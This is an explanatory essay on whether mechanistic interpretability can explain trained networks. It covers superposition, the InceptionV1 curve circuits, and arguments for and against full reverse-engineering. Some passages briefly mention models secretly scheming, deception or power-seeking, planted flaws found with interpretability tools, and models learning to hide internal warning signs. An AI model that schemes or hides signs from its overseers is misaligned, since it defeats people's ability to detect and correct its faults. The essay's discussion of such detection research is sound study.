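# Can the complexity of trained neural networks be explained mechanistically?

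## What is known about a trained network and what is not

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple arithmetic units, connected so that the results of some become the inputs of others. What the function does depends on a large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers through many small corrections, using a large amount of data. Neural networks can recognise images and translate text. The large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are also neural networks, and they write by predicting one fragment of text after another.

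Anyone with a trained network's weights can read every number and rerun the computation on any input, step by step, but nobody can fully explain how a large network produces its behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain that behaviour by the computations inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it. Researchers disagree about whether studying networks' internal computations can close this gap.

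### From one neuron to a patchwork

The basic unit is the neuron. It takes a list of numbers $x$, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one more number $b$ (the bias, which training also sets), and puts out the total, or zero if the total is negative:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

Suppose the weights are $w = (2, -1)$ and the bias is $-1$. On the input $(3, 1)$ the total is $6 - 1 - 1 = 4$, so the neuron outputs 4. On the input $(1, 4)$ the total is $2 - 4 - 1 = -3$, so the neuron outputs 0. This is all a neuron computes. Its output is zero on one side of a line and rises steadily on the other, with a crease along that line.

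For an input $x$ between 0 and 1, two neurons can be combined into the function $T(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(4x - 2)$. When $x$ is below one half, the second neuron outputs 0, so $T(x) = 2x$. Above one half, it outputs $4x - 2$, so $T(x) = 2x - (4x - 2) = 2 - 2x$. The graph is a tent made of two straight pieces, rising from 0 to 1 and then falling back to 0.

A second pair of neurons with the same weights can take $T(x)$ as its input. The input 0.3 then becomes 0.6 after the first pair and 0.8 after the second. Over the whole interval, the graph goes up, down, up and down, in four pieces, because the second pair folds the already folded output of the first. A third pair makes eight pieces, and $k$ pairs make $2^k$. Ten layers of two neurons therefore give 1,024 pieces, and twenty layers give more than a million. If the ten-layer network's twenty neurons were all in a single layer,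 the graph would have at most 21 pieces, because each neuron could add only one crease. With more inputs, the pieces become flat facets in a space of many dimensions, but a deep network can still produce far more of them than a single layer with the same number of neurons.

One short sentence accounts for all 1,024 pieces of the tent, because they come from folding the interval in half ten times. I think this shows that a deep network may be explainable even if it has a million pieces, too many for anyone to go through.

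 That sentence is available, though, only because someone chose the weights with it in mind. And it is easy to hide. Multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 3.7, divide its outgoing weights by 3.7, and the network computes exactly the same function, while the tidy 2s and 4s disappear from the file. Do this to all twenty neurons with twenty different factors, and a stranger who opens the file has real work to do. Trained networks arrive in that condition, and nobody knows beforehand whether there is a short sentence to find. (Nor does training have to use all the pieces that depth permits.)

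### Inside a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that strings together many layers of two kinds of component. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. This list, the residual stream, passes up through the layers, and each component adds something to it. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, if $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, then

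$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The stream at any point is thus the original list plus everything that earlier components have added. This lets researchers ask what each component contributed, which is one reason they find transformers comparatively convenient to study.

$\mathrm{Attn}$ stands for a set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. A head computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers, from the stream at each position. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at each position it can draw on, scales the results to get scores, and turns the scores into shares that add up to one. If the head can draw on only two positions, with scores of 2 and 0, their shares are about 0.88 and 0.12. The head then mixes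 the values in those proportions, and a final set of weights converts the mixture into an addition to the stream.

The $\mathrm{MLP}$ (multilayer perceptron) applies the neuron formula to many neurons at once, computing $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. Each row of $W_1$ holds the incoming weights of one neuron, and the corresponding column of $W_2$ holds what that neuron adds to the stream when it is active. The original transformer used ReLU, but later models often use smoother variants, and attention is not piecewise linear either. The picture of flat facets is therefore exact for plain ReLU networks but only a guide for a modern language model.

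A network's weights are fixed once training is over, while its activations, the values that neurons and layers take on a particular input, change with every prompt. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model by present standards, has about eight billion weights. Reading one per second without stopping would take about 250 years.

Training, not a programmer, sets those eight billion numbers. It starts from more or less random weights, runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to reduce the error. For example, a network with one weight, $w = 0.5$, might multiply its input by $w$. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 3, the network outputs 1 and the squared error is 4. The slope of the error with respect to $w$ is $2 \times (1 - 3) \times 2 = -8$. Subtracting 0.05 times that slope from $w$ raises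 it to 0.9, which moves the output to 1.8 and reduces the squared error to 1.44. Training a language model repeats this step many times on all the weights at once, with the next token of real text as the right answer.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process, which then produces the network's mechanisms. No one chooses an algorithm for adding numbers or rhyming, for example. Josh Batson, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said on Lawfare's podcast that since nobody programmed the models, nobody knows what strategies they have learned. He gave the example of a model that planned ahead when writing poetry, although no one had told it to.

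### Features, superposition and circuits

Barez and colleagues describe an easy case of working out what a neuron is for. The neuron's activation is high wherever the word "blue" occurs and close to zero elsewhere. When a researcher raises the activation by hand, the model's output shifts towards blue things, and when the researcher lowers it, the output shifts away from them. One could fairly label that neuron "blue". A feature is a property that a network represents, whether in one neuron or across several. Examples from image-recognition networks include curves, car wheels and floppy ears.

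The definition of a feature is less settled than the examples suggest. Olah (2023), one of the founders of the field, admitted in his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that he had no compelling definition. He did not want the definition to depend on human understanding, and suspected that a feature is something like a fundamental unit of the network's computation, but did not know how to make that precise. Barez and colleagues use a working definition in which a feature is a geometric structure in the activations that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects its expression.

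Many neurons respond to several things that have no evident connection. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in the space of activations. For example, two neurons could represent three features, A, B and C, as the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, which are about 120 degrees apart. The measured strength of a feature is the dot product of the two activations with that feature's direction, or zero if the product is negative.

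| Features present | The two activations | Measured strength of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

A single feature comes through perfectly, but two at once come through at half strength, and three cancel out. So the scheme is useful if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. Olah reports the same pattern in small artificial networks whose features the researchers had fixed in advance. When the features were always present, the network stored only as many as it had dimensions, but as they became rarer it stored more, up to five in two dimensions.

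This makes the network harder to explain. The second activation in the table is high for B, low for C and zero for A, so it can't be labelled with a single feature. Reading both activations together helps but doesn't remove the ambiguity. The pair $(0.5, 0.87)$ could mean that A and B are both present, or that a fourth feature D, which happens to point in that direction, is present. To tell which, a researcher has to examine many inputs and assume that few features are present at once. Sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to recover the features, rely on the same assumption.

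Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because, as Barez and colleagues note, Lecomte and others have shown that such neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Methods that assume superposition can also find interpretable features where there is no superposition. It seems safe to make the more modest claim, as Sharkey and colleagues do, that neurons, heads and layers need not be the natural units of the computation.

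A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation, and describing one explains how some features produce others. In one of Olah's examples, a car detector in an image network receives strong positive weights from a window detector at the top of its field and from a wheel detector at the bottom. The weights mean little until the features at both ends have been identified, but then they show how the network combines those features to detect a car. For curve detectors, he and his colleagues used their explanation to rebuild the circuit from scratch, which is a much harder test than finding a plausible label.

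In language models, the nodes of a circuit may be attention heads, MLP layers or features. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces one ability across a collection of prompts, while others trace how features led to the output on a single prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, most of these methods explain the choice of one token, and behaviour over a long answer is still hard to trace.

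### What exactly is missing

Researchers can record every product, sum and activation for any given input. They can also change any weight and measure the effect, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. But knowing the arithmetic lets them predict an output only by doing the full calculation. They lack a shorter account of what the intermediate numbers represent, why the steps together produce the observed behaviour, and what the network would do on inputs that nobody has run.

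Olah compares the weights to a compiled program, the machine instructions that a computer executes. Ordinary software also has source code that its programmers wrote and can read, but a neural network never had any. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* draws a similar contrast with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. It is a page on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI. According to the page, Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what each number in the program meant and roughly what would happen if it were changed.

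The same page gives an example of current success. Language models often answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had gathered data on what made each position in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct most active, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When they asked the model to compare the two numbers, some of the strongest activations were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In dates and verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly.

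Removing the associations removed the mistake, which is good evidence that they influenced it. This does not show how the model compares two decimals when it gets them right. Yudkowsky says he applauded the demonstration, but adds that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

### The claim that the problem was solved

In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent President Biden an open letter which said of the "black box" nature of AI models that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The letter used this claim to argue that open-source models are safe, but it did not name the advancements. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack. The firm later repeated the claim in the same words to the UK Parliament.

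Researchers who work on the problem rejected the statement outright. If Anyone Builds It reports that Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said almost anyone in machine learning should have known it was false. That page and *Lies and deception* (Lovely and a co-author, 2024), an article on the firm's campaign against a Californian AI bill, were both written by critics of the firm's position, but the admissions they report came from the other side. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, conceded that the statement was untrue, and Carmack called it "clearly incorrect", saying he had not proofread what he signed. Three years later, Barez and colleagues still describe the gap as open.

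### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Much of the argument about whether networks can be explained mixes up three questions: whether an explanation exists, whether people can find it, and whether a person could understand it once it was found.

In a trivial sense an explanation always exists, because the weights and the rules of arithmetic account for every output. The serious question is whether a much shorter, or better organised, explanation exists. The folding network has one that a person can grasp at once, though it may take some effort to find after the rescaling. The explanation of a network that had only memorised a million unrelated facts might be easy to find, entry by entry, but far too long for anyone to hold in mind.

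AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* quotes a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that if simple rules existed for telling whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem ages ago. Hinton's remark treats people's failure to find such rules as evidence that none exist. This has some force, since many able people had tried to write them by hand. But they had no working network to study, and people might still be able to recognise rules that are too intricate to invent. The article itself doubts that a paragraph could capture a model's behaviour, because a model that fitted into a paragraph would hardly need so many weights. That may be right, but a person can understand things that take much more than a paragraph to explain.

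Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that it was impossible to find out how the models operate. Even if researchers do find out, the explanation might not be satisfying, because Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts that are coherent and recur across many contexts but have no natural description in any human language.

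## The view that networks can be reverse-engineered

Some researchers think people can take a trained network apart and work out how it operates, as an engineer might with an unfamiliar machine. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) makes this case in three claims. The first is that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions in its activations. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits, which people can study rigorously and understand. The third, called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks, even those with different tasks.

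In "Zoom In" (2020), Chris Olah and his colleagues presented their three claims about neural networks as speculative. They noted that biologists kept two of the three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, but that the third, about how cells form, turned out to be badly wrong. Their method also came from biology. Most earlier work had looked for a simple account of a whole network, whereas they proposed to spend thousands of hours studying single neurons and weights. They expected a mess and were surprised by how much order they found.

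### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

Their founding example comes from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, including about a hundred breeds of dog. It is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in the image. In one of its early layers, ten neurons respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each to curves facing a different way. Training rewarded only correct categories, so nobody had set out to create curve detectors.

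Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, broke the statement "these neurons detect curves" into four claims: curves themselves, rather than something that merely accompanies them, make the neurons fire (give an output above zero); the neurons fire for curves of many sizes, colours and textures; they have no important second function; and together they cover every orientation.

To test the first claim, the researchers adjusted the pixels of an image step by step to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when they also optimized for variety among the images. This is good evidence of causation, because everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation. But it only shows what produces extreme activations. Cammarata therefore sampled images from across one neuron's whole range of activations and sorted more than 800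 of them by hand without seeing the activations. He found that strong activations reliably went with curves.

The neuron fires in about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and these weak activations were harder to interpret. So the researchers weighted each case by the strength of the activation. If a neuron fires ten times at strength 1 and once at strength 20, the one strong firing accounts for two thirds of the total output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output, which is less than the name "curve detector" might suggest.

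The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. When they traced which earlier neurons had caused an activation, they often found a faint curve that Cammarata had missed, and they suggested that the neuron was better than a person at detecting these. They may be right, but if every disagreement between the labels and the neuron is resolved by assuming that the neuron is correct, the labels can never provide evidence against the hypothesis.

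Artificial images avoid this problem, because the experimenter knows what is in them. The researchers drew curves with chosen orientations and radii, and some of these raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference, and angles produced weaker responses than rounded shapes. However, changes in a curve that a person could barely see sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations, so "curve" summarises well what the neuron responds to but does not reliably predict its exact output.

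Olah and colleagues then studied how the network forms these neurons from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. The positive weights from these early detectors to a later curve detector lie along an arc. At each point on the arc, early detectors whose orientation matches the curve there have positive weights, and those with the opposite orientation have negative weights. As a made-up example, suppose three early detectors along the arc each have a weight of 0.5 and the later neuron has a bias of −0.8. A full curve activates all three at strength 1, so the total is 0.7 and the neuron fires. A straight line that matches the arc only in the middle activates one, so the total is −0.3 and the neuron outputs 0. Later neurons with other orientations have the same pattern of weights, rotated.

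*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) used this account to build the circuit by hand. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes how a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. The circuit has around 50,000 weights, but a short program can produce them because many of the neurons are rotated copies of one another. The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations much as the trained ones did. They handled colour and texture less well, so the explanation was missing something that the trained network does.

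This is strong evidence that people can understand part of a trained network, because a wrong account of the circuit would have been very unlikely to yield thousands of weights that work together. But the researchers spent months on the curve family, which they had expected to take a week, although they say they understood the basics at first glance.

The ten curve-detecting neurons leave gaps in the range of orientations, and neurons that respond to two orientations at once help to fill them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders uncovered additional curve detectors in these gaps, which were not apparent from individual neurons. Researchers had therefore missed some curve detectors despite studying single neurons very carefully. This fits the claim that features are directions and need not be single neurons.

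### From ten neurons to a large network

Olah estimated in 2020 that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. He also said that "no human being understands any non-trivial neural network", and he challenged the field to explain one completely.

Results from the deeper layers were mixed. Olah and colleagues found one set of neurons for dog heads facing left and another for dog heads facing right. The two sets inhibit each other over several layers before later neurons combine them. When the researchers removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right, which fits this account. But the next layer spreads the signal from the car detector, which combines windows with wheels, over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This superposition makes weights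 hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

A large language model has millions of neurons and probably many more features. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) explains why he thinks it might still be understandable. A hundred features that can each be present or absent have $2^{100}$ combinations, about $10^{30}$, but a hundred descriptions are enough if each feature can be understood independently. Olah hopes that a similar simplification is possible above the level of individual features, because features often come in families. Curve detectors are one family, which varies by orientation, and other families vary by size or colour. In language models, he and his colleagues saw neurons that seemed to respond to a particular token in a particular language.

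Suppose a model had such a neuron for each of 1,000 words in each of 20 languages. One rule and two lists, with 1,020 entries in total, would describe all 20,000 neurons. Olah compares this to a large database, which people can understand despite its many entries because it is organised. How much shorter the description gets depends on how regular the family is. If one neuron in ten broke the rule, there would be 2,000 exceptions to list, about twice as many as the entries in the two lists. The existence of families doesn't show how many exceptions a large model contains.

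Universality would also save work, because an explanation found in one network would help with the next. Olah and colleagues saw curve detectors in three other image networks (AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), but they called their evidence for universality anecdotal. If universality is mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope those models stop changing every year.

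Olah argues that researchers who skip the neurons and start with larger structures tend to find whatever they are looking for. For example, a layer might detect snouts, fur and eyes but not yet combine them. A researcher who suspects that the layer detects dog heads can train a simple classifier on its activations, and the classifier will predict dog heads very well. The researcher will then wrongly conclude that the layer contains a dog-head feature. Olah wants researchers to be able to check such claims against circuits, much as programmers can check what a program does by reading its machine instructions, even though they don't usually work at that level. He calls the essay's ideas extremely speculative, and most of its examples come from image networks, because superposition has made similar structures much harder to find in language models.

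### Why there should be an explanation to find

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give a more general argument in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their Explanatory View Hypothesis is that neural networks contain implicit explanations, and that researchers can extract and understand them. They base it on the fact that trained networks generalise, meaning they do well on inputs that weren't in their training data.

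On this view, the natural world has regularities that appear in data about it. A network that had only memorised its training data would have no basis for answering new questions, so one that answers them well must have learned some of these regularities. The network's internal computations produce its answers, so what it learned must be somewhere in them. A description of those computations therefore explains the answers, and the researcher's job is to discover this explanation rather than invent a plausible one.

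Ayonrinde and Jaburi define structure as compressibility. A system has structure if something shorter than its observations can generate them. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of an idealised pendulum's positions.

Reverse-engineering a network requires more than matching its outputs. Suppose a network computes $x^2 + 2x$ by adding 1 to $x$, squaring the result and subtracting 1. An explanation that says the network adds 2 to $x$ and multiplies the result by $x$ would predict the right output for every $x$ but be wrong about how the network computes it. For $x = 3$, the network computes 4, then 16, then 15, while the explanation gives 5, then 15. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer, over a given set of inputs. They also require the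 explanation to give a causal chain without gaps and to be open to refutation.

The argument from generalisation establishes that a network must have found some regularity that connects its inputs with their labels. A network with one million weights of 16 bits each, for example, has 16 million bits in all. If it sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, each label takes about 10 bits, so it has room to memorise the labels of a million training pictures, which take up 10 million bits. But if it also labels ten million new pictures correctly, it has produced 110 million bits of correct labels from 16 million bits of weights, which luck cannot explain.

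The argument does not show that a description shorter than 16 million bits exists, and 16 million bits is about as much text as several novels. A shorter description than the network itself may not exist.

The hypothesis explains what researchers are looking for, but it does not establish that people will understand the regularities they find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to people, and they point out that compressing a file does not generally make it easier to understand. They therefore need a further premise, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which states that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. They present it as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it.

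InceptionV1 offers some support for the assumption. Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond when one side of an image patch is full of fine detail and the other side is smooth. This baffled them until they realised that the contrast helps to detect an object's boundary, especially when the background is out of focus. They had not anticipated this feature, but it was easy to understand once they had found it, so people can sometimes understand a network's concepts even when those concepts are unfamiliar.

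However, the early layers of an image network are a favourable place to look, because people know a lot about lines, edges and curves. Olah noted that some networks trained to play Atari games mostly did not seem to learn features that track meaningful properties. Those networks may not have generalised much, which would fit the argument, but someone would have to show that. Even Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a network may have memorised some answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb.

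### Complete understanding as a research goal

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the attempt to understand networks fully, which he calls ambitious mechanistic interpretability. Some researchers have moved to more limited goals. Nanda describes his own team's move in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

Gao thinks that understanding a model's mechanisms would help researchers in the way a debugger helps programmers, especially when the model's behaviour fits more than one hypothesis, as it might if the model were secretly scheming. A programmer can look for a fault by printing a few values each time the program runs, but each run reveals little, and the picture that builds up may be misleading. With a debugger, the programmer can inspect the program directly, and often finds several false assumptions at once. Gao also argues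 that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters a great deal to him because future AI systems may be very different from present ones.

He says the field can measure its progress and describes two kinds of test. One checks explanations of features. Researchers write down when a feature should be active, use that description to predict its activations, and put the predictions into the model in place of the real values. If the explanation is right, the model should work as well as before. The other checks explanations of circuits, using a method such as causal scrubbing. Researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs wherever their explanation implies the swap should make no difference.

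Gao himself says that every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strictest tests researchers can devise. He takes this as a sign that there is plenty of room to improve, and he wants the field to reward rigour even when the results look no more impressive than earlier ones. But a test that every method fails cannot show which method is closest to passing. For now, researchers must rely on weaker tests for feedback, and a method that does well on those might never pass the strict ones.

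Gao's main evidence of progress is his team's work on language models trained to have few connections. The circuits in these models are far smaller than one that researchers had found for a simple language task in an ordinary model. He hopes to start with a fully interpretable model the size of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and apply what researchers learn from it to GPT-2. He admits that full understanding "might not even be possible", but thinks the possible benefits justify the attempt. That is a reasonable argument for funding the research, but not evidence that it will succeed.

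In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei instead hopes for an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would very probably reveal a wide range of problems in a model, such as a tendency to deceive or seek power. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability will reach this point within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei worries that even this could be too late, because he thinks extremely capable AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

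Amodei's scan could work even if Gao's complete explanation turned out to be impossible, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing what every cell in the body is doing. The scan's success would therefore not show that a complete explanation exists. As early evidence for the scan, Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The result is encouraging, but finding a planted flaw is easier than establishing that a model has no serious flaws.

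### An objection in three steps

A comment posted under Gao's essay asks what full understanding would mean, and finds a problem with each of three answers.

The most demanding standard for explaining an AI system is that some person could answer any question about it without handing the work to another system. The commenter considers this unattainable because the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no one person can keep it all in mind.

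Perhaps, then, with plenty of time, the person needs only to look up the details relevant to each question. The commenter replies that a perfect answer would also require an argument that nothing elsewhere in the system invalidates it. To make that argument, the person would again need to take in all the detail.

This second step does not follow. Suppose researchers understand one part of a network, which favours a certain answer by 3 points, and can prove that all the other parts together shift the balance by at most 1 point. The network will then give that answer whatever the other parts do. Programmers rely on similar limits when they work on one part of a large program, because good design restricts how the other parts can interfere. But nobody designed a trained network to have such limits, and a proof that the other parts shift the balance by at most 50 points would be useless here.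 The objection therefore shows that those who favour looking up details need a way to prove tight limits on the effects of the parts they have not examined, but not that the idea is impossible in principle.

The third answer is to aim for good but fallible arguments rather than certainty, in the hope that these will still be much more reliable than cruder methods. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this, but now thinks that two discoveries make it hard in practice. One is self-repair, in which later components make up for a component that researchers have removed. The other is negative heads, which are attention heads that lower the score of an answer other heads support. Suppose one head adds 3 points to an answer's score and a negative head responds by subtracting 2. If researchers remove the first head, the negative head may stop subtracting, so the score falls by only 1 point.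 The researchers could then conclude that the first head adds 1 point rather than 3.

The commenter adds that someone who has retreated this far might as well call the work pragmatic interpretability. This is partly a dispute about words, since the commenter likes most of the ambitious research programmes and wants them to continue. The commenter objects to promoting a goal that is probably impossible by describing how good it would be to reach it.

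Other commenters defended the ambitious approach mainly by arguing that it would be valuable. One argued that pragmatic methods usually look for a warning sign inside a model and then try to remove it, which can teach the model to hide the sign. Deeper understanding might let researchers correct the underlying cause, and might be harder for a model to evade. This commenter thought researchers could still plausibly succeed in time, because some existing programmes look promising, there may be more than a few years left, and AI might do much of the work. Another proposed explaining one-layer models completely before moving on to two layers and then four. These are good reasons to keep trying, but the objection remains that one person cannot hold all the detail of a large model in mind.

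A mathematician in the same discussion raised a possibility that the three answers leave out. Researchers might be able to divide all the relevant inputs into small groups and find a mechanistic explanation for each group, even if no single explanation works for all of them. A person could then understand any one case by using the explanation for its group. But they would still have to know which explanation applied to a new input, and whether the groups covered every input the model might receive.

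## The view that networks are too complex for human explanation

Completely reverse-engineering a network makes sense only if people can understand what they find inside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can, but sceptics think this is false for large networks. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott made a broad case for the sceptical view in their May 2025 AI Frontiers essay. They compare AI models to the weather and the human mind, which people don't explain by starting from the smallest parts.

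### Many small causes

Hendrycks and Hiscott define a complex system as one in which countless weak connections link a huge number of components. The connections are nonlinear, so the effect of one component depends on what others are doing. Such systems have emergent properties, which appear only when there are enough components. Meteorologists therefore don't trace single molecules, and few psychologists try to calculate how much each neuron contributes to a thought. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that models often keep their overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and they conclude that the organisation of the components matters more than any single component.

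Proponents of this view also argue from tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it into words. A driver who picks one parking space over the one next to it often can't say why, because many subconscious factors went into the choice. Suppose there are 400 considerations worth 0.1 points each, with 210 favouring the left-hand space and 190 the right. The left wins by 21 points to 19, and would still win if any one of its considerations were removed, so no single one is the reason. A full explanation would have to list all 400, while the short explanation that slightly more considerations favoured the left leaves out what would have changed the driver's mind.

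Researchers can read and change every activation in a network, while drivers cannot inspect their own neurons, so people's failure to explain themselves is weak evidence that networks can't be explained. But if a network's choice depends on 400 small effects, even perfect measurement will not shorten the list. Some choices are simpler, as the repair of Llama's mistake about 9.11 and 9.9 showed.

The comparison with the weather applies only to mechanistic explanations that start at the lowest level. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the charge that the field is reductionist. They point out that biologists find mechanisms inside mechanisms. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a neuron as a simple event in a larger mechanism, or explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both levels are real,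 and which is more useful depends on the question. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, start from a worry much like the sceptics', that explaining an AI system piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole, but they recommend mechanistic research as the remedy.

### Rules that nobody could write

Hinton's remark about pedestrians, which Hendrycks and Hiscott quote, rests on programmers' failure to write simple rules. Other cases from the history of AI strengthen this argument. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which helped at first, but progress levelled off and general methods that used far more computation overtook these programs. Early vision programs, for example, searched images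 for edges or simple solid shapes, and researchers later replaced them with neural networks.

Sutton concludes that "the actual contents of minds are tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that people should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetries. His advice is about how to build AI systems. He wants developers to build in methods that can discover complexity on their own. He does not discuss the separate question of whether people could later understand what those methods had discovered.

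The vision example offers some hope for human explanation. Neural networks outperformed programs that searched for edges, but the networks also learned edge and curve detectors. The early researchers had identified some of the right parts but could not supply the rest, including thousands of suitable weights. Their failure is evidence against explaining vision with a short list of rules, but much weaker evidence against explaining it with a long list that people could understand one rule at a time.

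### A short recipe and a long result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, explain why the list might have to be long. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The code specifies the architecture (how the units connect), the objective (the error that training reduces) and the learning rule (how the weights change). Students can understand all of this, and researchers can adapt it to new problems. But the trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording say they know nobody who feels they grasp how it tells a cat from a dog.

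Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the difference with two games. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows how many rules perfect play at Go would need. They think the rules for Go are "heavy tailed", meaning that the rules left out of any short list would still matter a great deal.

For example, suppose a game has a million rules, and the number of positions each rule settles is proportional to one divided by its rank, so the tenth rule settles a tenth as many as the first. The first ten rules would settle about 20% of positions and the first thousand about 52%, so even a book of a thousand rules would leave nearly half of positions unsettled. Settling 90% would take roughly 240,000 rules.

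Lillicrap and Kording also stress how many games of Go there are, perhaps $10^{1600}$ even if one counts only reasonably probable ones. That number alone is little evidence that Go is too complex to explain, because a game with very many positions can still have a simple winning strategy. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. With a hundred heaps of up to 1,023 objects there are about $10^{301}$ positions, but a player can win from every winnable position by always leaving an even number of ones in each column when the heap sizes are written in binary. Better evidence about Go is that people have tried for a very long time to explain it in instructional books, largely without success.

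For images and language, the argument rests on facts about the world. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, and that children and clowns often hold them. No general principle implies these facts, so any system that uses them must have stored them. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know about 30,000 categories of objects. Even at one kilobyte per category, this knowledge would take up 30 megabytes.

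Stored facts cannot be the whole explanation, because a Go network can learn by playing against itself, without any facts from outside. The rules of Go, the training program and the random starting weights then determine every final weight, provided the computers repeat the arithmetic exactly. Strictly speaking, an instruction to run the program is therefore a very short description of the trained network, but it doesn't explain why the network prefers one move to another. Lillicrap and Kording say only that compactness is necessary for understanding, and this case shows that it is not sufficient. People also need a description they can use without repeating the whole computation, and theorems on computational irreducibility concern when such shortcuts exist.

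Lillicrap and Kording are in one respect more pessimistic than Hendrycks and Hiscott, who expect higher-level patterns to be easier to understand than single components. The standard example of such a pattern is the temperature of a gas, which summarises the motion of countless atoms. Lillicrap and Kording argue that this summary works because the atoms are all alike, can swap places without changing anything and have short memories. Each cell in a brain, by contrast, may be unique, with a memory that effectively goes back to birth. They conclude that no compact summary of the brain's computation could perform the brain's tasks where the environment itself has no compact description. If the same is true of trained networks, a higher-level account will make some behaviour easier to describe but will omit much of what the network has learned.

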